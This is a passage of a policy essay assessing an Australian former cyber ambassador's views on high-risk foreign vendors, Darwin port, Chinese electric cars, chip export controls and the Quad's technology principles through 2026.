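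A new Critical Infrastructure Centre began advising on national security risks in 2017, but the separate national security test took effect only in January 2021. Feakin oversimplified this when he told the McCrary Institute that the board had no national security component at first and gained one in 2017. He is right, though, about the broader change, which is that officials now ask where the money and the people come from as well as the equipment.

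The dispute over Darwin's port is still unresolved. The Maritime Executive's *Darwin Port Arbitration Proceeds as Landbridge Denies Lease Negotiations* reported in November 2026 that Landbridge would not sell, although Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had promised to recover the port and said negotiations were under way. Landbridge had begun an arbitration claim in April under Australia's free trade agreement with China. It says three government reviews found no national security basis for intervening. The government's 2023 review did conclude that cancelling or varying the lease was unnecessary, so Landbridge can fairly ask what has changed.

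American pressure may be one answer. *US pressure over Chinese firm's Darwin Port lease* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a delegation from the US Congress raised the lease with senior ministers. It also quotes a Chinese expert who warned that ending the lease early would damage Australia's reputation with investors. The warning is plausible, even though Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper. The 5G decision was easier because the government made it before operators had bought the equipment.

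### Suppliers' suppliers

Feakin thinks too few companies look past their immediate suppliers to "their suppliers and their suppliers' suppliers", because the work is slow and expensive. The Australian government had already demanded more of its own departments by then. In July 2024 it told more than 1,300 public bodies to identify technology that a foreign state could control or manipulate, according to The Record's *Australia instructs government entities to check for tech exposed to foreign control*.

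A formal process for reviewing vendors followed in December 2024. The Department of Home Affairs' *Factsheet* explains that a foreign government might compel a vendor through ownership, domestic law or outside influence such as party membership. Buyers using the department's *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Risk Assessment Guidance* first fill in a questionnaire to see whether a vendor needs a full assessment. If it does, they weigh the hazard of its home jurisdiction against their own exposure. Pollock (2025) reported in *Compliance with foreign ownership guidance now mandatory for fed gov tech procurement* that the guidance is now mandatory for federal purchases of technology that handles official or classified information.

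This is better than a yes-or-no list of companies, because the same product can be acceptable in a library but not in a defence department. But the government won't publish its review framework, on security grounds, so vendors can't find out exactly what would satisfy the reviewers.

The Strategist's *Building trust into tech* says that decisions about vendors too often rest on instinct or political reaction. It recommends practical terms such as a duty to report incidents and a contractual right to leave, which would have been useful in Darwin.

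### Electric cars

In 2024 Feakin named Chinese electric cars as the next concern. He admired the innovation, but said the cars collect some data for no clear reason and may send it to a country whose laws give the state access. He also saw why governments hesitate. The European Union's climate targets depend heavily on electric cars, and Chinese companies are the main players.

In September 2026 the Australian television programme Four Corners illustrated Feakin's remark about car keys with a real car, showing a security company interfering with a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese pickup. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) explains that its researchers were simulating the remote access a manufacturer already has, not testing whether an outsider could break in. They needed physical access to install their software, which they then controlled remotely. They tapped into the car's internal wiring to switch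 off the lights and start the wipers. The car's protections stopped them from accessing its cameras.

The researchers had removed the car's SIM card and never touched BYD's systems, so the test doesn't show what BYD does with its access. It supports Feakin's point that a supplier's access is powerful, but not singling out China. Fortify Labs says the concern applies equally to American, European and other Asian manufacturers. *BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims* (Zurvas, 2026), a motoring article that calls the programme highly biased, reports that BYD has promised to fix the flaw in the car's entertainment system. BYD will send the fix over the air, using the kind of access the programme was about.

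The Australian government has been far more lenient with cars than with 5G. A senior officer of the domestic spy agency, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, has advised officials not to hold confidential conversations in internet-connected cars (SBS News, *More of these cars are entering Australia*, 2026). China has overtaken Japan as the largest exporter of vehicles to Australia (Youd, *China overtakes Japan as the largest vehicle exporter to Australia*, 2026). In October 2026 Defence Minister Richard Marles said Australia had made no move to restrict Chinese electric cars at its military bases, even though the US military had just banned BYD cars at an air base in Japan (CNA, *Australia has not taken steps to ban Chinese EVs at bases*, 2026).

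There is some logic to this, because a failed phone network affects everyone at once, while a microphone in a car mostly threatens the people in it. The reasoning is weaker if a manufacturer can send one command to its whole fleet.

### Transparency and data sovereignty

Feakin thinks Chinese products could become acceptable. If a provider can show how it uses data, where the data goes and who has access, he said in 2024, "then it's fair game". He added that such transparency "frankly doesn't exist right now".

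Feakin's condition for cars is more generous than his position on 5G. In Berlin, Morrissey had offered to meet roughly the same condition, with outside verification and centres in Germany and Brussels where governments could raise their concerns, and Feakin held that no safeguard worked. The two positions are consistent if the risks differ. An inspector can check where a car sends its data today, and a regulator can require a local server or a switch that turns the connection off. With a phone network, the fear was about what a supplier might do later, which openness now can't rule out. Feakin didn't draw this distinction himself, and without it he seems to offer carmakers a condition that Huawei never had the chance to meet.

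Feakin's change of mind on data sovereignty, the idea that a country should control its own data, may be smaller than it sounds. In 2019 he argued that a good cloud provider often protects data better than a country can at home, and that governments that insist on local storage may make bad economic decisions. Kleinhans replied that a server's location matters less than whose laws apply to it. When Feakin accepted the language of data sovereignty in 2024, he had a similar concern about cars, that Chinese law might apply to their data, but he had not become convinced that a server is safer because it is in Australia.

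Storing data locally only partly addresses that worry. If BYD kept its data in Sydney but staff in China could still read it, Beijing could order them to do so.

### Advanced chips

The danger with advanced chips is that the supply might stop. Feakin said in 2024 that everyone could now see how much of the world's high-end production is in Taiwan, which Beijing claims. The United States responded to this risk by offering $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022 and restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China.

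Feakin said the US share of high-end chips had risen from under 10% to over 10% in two years and should reach 30% or more. He must have meant manufacturing, since American companies such as Nvidia already lead in design. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, published by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group in May 2024, forecast that the US share of capacity for the most advanced logic chips would rise from zero in 2022 to 28% in 2032. For chips of all kinds, it forecast that the share would rise from 10% to 14%.

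Feakin's 30% is therefore close to a published forecast, but that forecast comes from an industry that benefits from the subsidies, and it is for a date eight years away. His starting figure looks more like the US share of all chips. It is doubtful that America had already passed 10% of advanced chips, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, began volume production at its first Arizona plant only in late 2024.

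His estimate of a five-year lead is harder to check. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machine needed for the most advanced chips, but that it had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. On that timetable, five years was a fair guess, perhaps a little low, though a first working chip is a long way from mass production.

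The restrictions may also have strengthened Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers. Zhang (2025), who studies innovation at UTS, wrote that Beijing had encouraged industry associations to steer companies away from American chips and had restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers need, including gallium and germanium. To Beijing, an American chipmaker is now a high-risk vendor because Washington can order it to stop supplying China. In Berlin, Mueller had predicted much the same outcome.

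Until recently, the controls had a large gap because Chinese AI companies could use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cited unnamed sources who said the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

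If Moonshot is right, the American lead in chips is as valuable as Feakin said. But Chinese companies got within months of the best American models partly by using American chips, so in 2024 it was too early to call the restrictions a success. It was more reasonable to call the subsidies a success, at least at attracting investment.

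## What can the Quad and other partners do together?

Australia, unlike the United States, cannot pay companies to build chip factories or forbid them to sell to China on a scale that would matter. It buys most of its critical technology abroad, and if it alone refuses a product, the maker can usually do without the sale. A group of buyers is harder to ignore, so middle powers like Australia look for partners.

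In the 2021 Strategy, DFAT committed Australia to shaping the design, development and use of critical technology. One way to do this is through technical standards, the agreed specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. A security feature written into a standard will appear even in products that no Australian official inspects. A mid-sized country can rarely decide alone what a standards body adopts, but it can strengthen a position that others share.

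Partners can also give Australia things it lacks, most obviously through the Quad, a diplomatic grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States that has no permanent secretariat. *Networked* (2021), a report from the American think tank CNAS, recommended that Australia press the other members for joint research, easier movement of engineers and a shared "research cloud" of computing power and data for AI. CNAS thought Australia was well placed to lead because it was the smallest of the four economies and had strong ties with the other three.

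### Left and right of arc

Feakin told the McCrary Institute that governments should set clear outer limits for a technology, including values, and leave developers room inside them. He called these limits the "left and right of arc", a military phrase for the edges of the area a soldier on watch is responsible for. He also wants companies to feel comfortable trying new tools, because an economy where companies fear them will lose money.

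This is sensible, because Feakin admits that governments are bad at getting ahead of new technology, and a broad outer limit should go out of date more slowly than a detailed rule. But turning a value into a limit is difficult. An engineer cannot work out from "respect privacy" how long a car may store its location, and Feakin gave no example of a limit he would set.

A government's limits also bind only the companies it can regulate. Most companies building advanced AI and chips are regulated mainly by the United States, China or another country rather than Australia, so the formula only works well for Australia if larger countries set similar limits.

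### What Australia set up

The Quad Tech Network, which Australia established in 2020, pays think tanks and universities in the four countries to research technology policy. Feakin's department funded its first two phases and the Department of Home Affairs funded the third, according to the ANU National Security College, which manages the network. CNAS was one of the four original partners, which may bear on its view that Australia should lead. The network began with research papers and in 2023 added a meeting of officials and outside experts. It is not an official Quad body and can't commit a government to anything.

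In June 2020 Australia and India agreed to work together on cyber security and related technologies. Australia backed the agreement with 12.7 million Australian dollars over four years for joint research and for helping other countries defend their networks. That is a little over three million dollars a year, which is enough for research projects and exchanges but not for developing a new technology.

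Feakin also co-chaired an annual Cyber and Tech Retreat with Denmark's tech ambassador. The first, held in San Francisco and Silicon Valley in 2019, brought officials from 21 countries together with academics and senior executives of American technology companies. The meetings are private, so outsiders can't judge what they achieved. Going to the companies made sense, though, because they often have more say than governments over how a technology works. Ford and Clifford (2021) make the same observation in *Embracing Difference*, a paper for the Quad Tech Network, but warn that governments that work closely with large technology companies risk letting them capture policy.

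Feakin says cyber security aid for the Pacific and Southeast Asia grew from a million dollars to well over 100 million. The first figure seems to be a starting budget and the second a six-year total, so the annual budget grew less than the comparison suggests, though the increase was still large.

The projects included a cyber security operations centre in Papua New Guinea. Feakin wanted partners to see what was happening on their networks "with their own capability". A government that can find an intruder itself doesn't have to rely on Australia's account, and is presumably more willing to join in naming the state responsible. He praised Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand for copying the cyber agencies of countries such as the United States and Australia. He called the Pacific islands a weak spot, because every new internet connection also brings new attackers. Australia had built the Coral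 Sea cable to connect some of those islands. Feakin considered undersea cables the weakest part of the internet's physical infrastructure and wanted more spare routes.

### The three Quad texts

Quad leaders published their first set of technology principles in Washington in September 2021. The principles state that democratic values and human rights should shape technology, and that nobody should misuse it for "authoritarian surveillance and oppression" or to spread disinformation (Quad, 2021). The four governments expect suppliers to be trustworthy, transparent and accountable, and developers to build in security from the start. They promise to cooperate on supply chains with partners who share their values. They also support free competition in which "the best technical solutions succeed", and accept that state subsidies can help if governments award them openly.

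Those last two promises can conflict. A Chinese base station might be the best technical solution but come from a supplier the four governments don't trust, and the text does not explain which promise should take priority.

The second set, on critical technology supply chains, followed at the Tokyo summit in May 2022. The leaders' communiqué called it "a cooperative foundation" for making the region's supply chains more resilient, according to iTnews' *Quad countries to boost CERT cooperation*. The communiqué also included more practical commitments to share information between members' computer emergency teams and coordinate security standards for buying software.

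They also signed a memorandum on finding more 5G suppliers and testing Open RAN. Open RAN uses open interfaces in the radio part of a mobile network, so that an operator can combine equipment from several makers. It addresses a problem for countries that exclude Huawei from 5G, which have few large suppliers left to choose from.

The third set of principles, from 2023, covers standards. The Quad members support industry-led standards, adopted by consensus through open and impartial procedures. They want standards to protect privacy and security and to manage unwanted bias, and they oppose using standards to force companies to hand over technology. They describe the principles as "voluntary" and recommend them to governments and standards organisations.

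Leadership by industry benefits the United States, which has the largest technology companies, more than it benefits Australia. But it still lets Australian companies and experts take part, which they might not be able to do if governments negotiated everything. The members also launched a network to increase their influence over international standards, as the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Critical and Emerging Technology* explains. This is slightly at odds with their praise for impartial procedures, although CNAS reports that China has its own plan to gain influence over standards.

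There is no public evidence that Feakin drafted any of these texts. By 2023 Home Affairs was Australia's lead agency in the Quad's technology working group, and by his own account he had already left office. He didn't mention the Quad in the McCrary interview, even when the conversation turned to regional partners. The 2021 principles do fit his formula, since they set broad limits based on values and let companies compete within them.

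### Do the members agree with one another?

Ford and Clifford had raised the main objection seven months before the first text appeared. They warned that high-level principles such as fairness or sovereignty can become "fig leaves", because governments agree on the words but understand and apply them differently. Their example was data and privacy, where the four Quad countries have different rules. The Australian government had paid for this advice, and the Quad then published the kind of principles Ford and Clifford had warned about.

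India is the clearest case of disagreement within the Quad. In 2019 it refused to join a G20 declaration on digital trade and data flows that the other three members signed, because it wanted to keep more control over data at home. Feakin was opposing the language of data sovereignty at the United Nations in those years, so one of Australia's closest technology partners was closer on this issue to the governments he was arguing against.

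Yet India has been tougher than Australia on Chinese software. According to CNAS, India banned 59 Chinese apps in June 2020, after a deadly border clash, and another 118 that September. Its technology ministry called the first group a threat to India's sovereignty. India and Australia can therefore exclude the same Chinese company for different reasons, and cooperation based only on shared worry about China may not extend to rules for data or AI.

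Progress has been slow for other reasons too. ASPI's *The Quad’s role in tech diplomacy* (2023) called the scope of the technology working group "fairly modest" and noted that Japan and India had traditionally been more cautious about collaborating than the United States and Australia. The United States Studies Centre's *Meeting the moment* (2026) reports on a private discussion among 35 officials and experts from the four countries. They thought the Quad had struggled to deliver much of what it had announced, and that domestic politics, particularly in India, had held back cooperation on technology. Most of them wanted the Quad to succeed, which makes their criticism more convincing.

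Vague agreement has some value. The Lowy Institute's *The Quad’s work does not stop between summits* argues that an informal grouping lets the four countries cooperate where their interests overlap without first settling their other differences. That is a good defence of joint work on cables or mobile networks, but a weak defence of the principles, which were meant to state what the members agree on.

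### Countries that don't want to choose

The Quad's offers also have to appeal to countries outside it. Many governments in Southeast Asia and the Pacific trade heavily with China, want good relations with both sides and have small budgets. Feakin acknowledged that China competes in the region on price. Participants in the Sydney discussion went further, saying that China can supply technology at scale and below market value and that the Quad should compete in only a few areas.

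They also found that the Quad's name can be unhelpful in Southeast Asia, where critics see the group as an anti-China project. Smaller countries would rather receive help from one country than from the Quad as a whole, according to the United States Studies Centre. Coordinating behind the scenes is still useful, because donors have sometimes offered the same country English lessons four times over. On this evidence, the bilateral aid Feakin managed was probably a better choice than a joint Quad programme would have been.

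Ford and Clifford advised offering partners what is useful to them as well as what is "right". They cautioned against asking poorer countries to give up prosperity and autonomy for someone else's security. Palau is an encouraging example. It wanted better connections, and in 2023 the Quad agreed to help it install the first Open RAN network in the Pacific. But Palau has fewer than 20,000 people, so its network can't show whether the technology is affordable in Indonesia, where Chinese technology companies are expanding.

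In his introduction to the 2021 Strategy, Feakin promised that Australia would always work with others, "including those who do not necessarily share our views". This is more open than the Quad texts, which welcome all nations to support the Quad's principles but invite them to endorse a finished document. Feakin's promise could include negotiating the text with such countries. The region's governments would probably find that more attractive, but Australia would have to accept some rules it doesn't like.

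### The Quad in 2026

The Quad's leaders did not meet between September 2024 and November 2026, but their foreign ministers continued to. Shalal (2026) reported in *Rubio hosts meeting of Indo-Pacific Quad, wraps up G20 gathering* that the ministers' meeting in Atlanta on 31 October was their third of the year. The ministers said they intended to provide more than $85 million to widen access to trusted AI and other technology in the Indo-Pacific. They also planned to look for weak points in the supply of chips and AI hardware, and to choose priority countries for work on 5G and 6G. Jha (2026) reported in *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans (Ld)* that they did not specify how much each country would pay or how they would distribute the money.

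At the Manila summit on 17 November, the leaders endorsed the new fund, the "Super Intelligence Accelerator", and promised closer cooperation on cyber security and undersea cables. Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for all AI. A footnote in the Quad (2026) statement explains that in the other three countries the term means artificial intelligence, so the members now use different names for the technology.

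More importantly, the Manila statement does not mention democracy or human rights. In 2021 the leaders put both in the first sentence of their technology principles. The statement is a short press release, and the earlier principles still stand. But the participants in Sydney had also recommended presenting economic projects in terms of commercial interests instead of democratic values. That may well make the Quad's offers easier to accept in Southeast Asia, but it also drops the part of Feakin's formula that distinguishes it from ordinary industrial policy.

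It is also unclear how firmly Washington supports the Quad. Ken Moriyasu of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, advised India not to read too much into Quad statements, saying they represent the State Department and "certainly not the Pentagon" (Business Standard's *Quad taking Indo-Pacific security more seriously now, say analysts* (2026)).

The State Department cut back its work on cyber diplomacy in 2025, splitting its cyber bureau into three and reducing the staff. The post of cyber ambassador, the American equivalent of Feakin's old job, was vacant from the start of the current Trump administration until the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady in August 2026, according to Matishak (2026), in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*. One of Feakin's few regrets was that he left just as the first US cyber ambassador arrived. During the vacancy, his successors in Canberra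 had no American counterpart of the same rank for about a year and a half.

Australia has responded by adding partners. In her *Address to the Australian Defence Science, Technology and Research Summit* (2026), Foreign Minister Penny Wong described an "amplified middle power diplomacy" that uses a network of relationships to shape the region. She said Australia was working more closely on defence and technology with several partners, including the other three Quad members and the European Union, but she did not mention the Quad itself. In July, Australia joined an initiative to shape 6G before particular suppliers become entrenched. Collinson (2026), an analyst at UTS, notes that Australia is acting earlier than it did on 5G, and says the test is whether the initiative produces funding and viable suppliers or only more diplomatic meetings.

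### China's offer

In July 2025, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese prepared to visit China, the Chinese ambassador, Xiao Qian, proposed widening China's free trade agreement with Australia to new fields including AI (AAP's *China wants AI in expanded trade deal with Australia*). Olbrycht-Palmer reported in *PM unclear on Chinese AI offer amid Trump turbulence* that Albanese neither accepted nor rejected the idea. During the visit, the two governments agreed to review the trade deal, and DFAT collected public submissions until March 2026.

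In 2026, Beijing's envoy Xiao called Australia's resistance to AI collaboration a "great pity" and said the door was "completely stopped, closed" for now, according to Rintoul in *Beijing’s envoy says Australia’s resistance to AI collaboration ‘great pity’*. He suggested joint research and commercial ventures, and said China would discuss Australia's reservations and go at a pace that suited Australia.

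Canberra seems to have decided against substantive cooperation, even allowing for an ambassador's incentive to exaggerate a refusal. It has some good reasons, since a joint venture can pass on knowledge with military uses and create the kind of dependence that Australia rejected in 5G. These reasons apply less to, say, research on preventing AI accidents, which would benefit both countries.

A blanket refusal is also hard to reconcile with Feakin's promise to work with those who hold different views, and with the government's usual approach, which Collinson (2026) describes in *The Pacific Review* as opposing China on security and governance while cooperating where both sides gain. Feakin's condition for Chinese products is openness about where data goes and who can see it. Canberra could apply that condition to individual projects and reject those that fail it. Meanwhile, Australian companies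 can download China's open-weight models without an agreement between the two governments.
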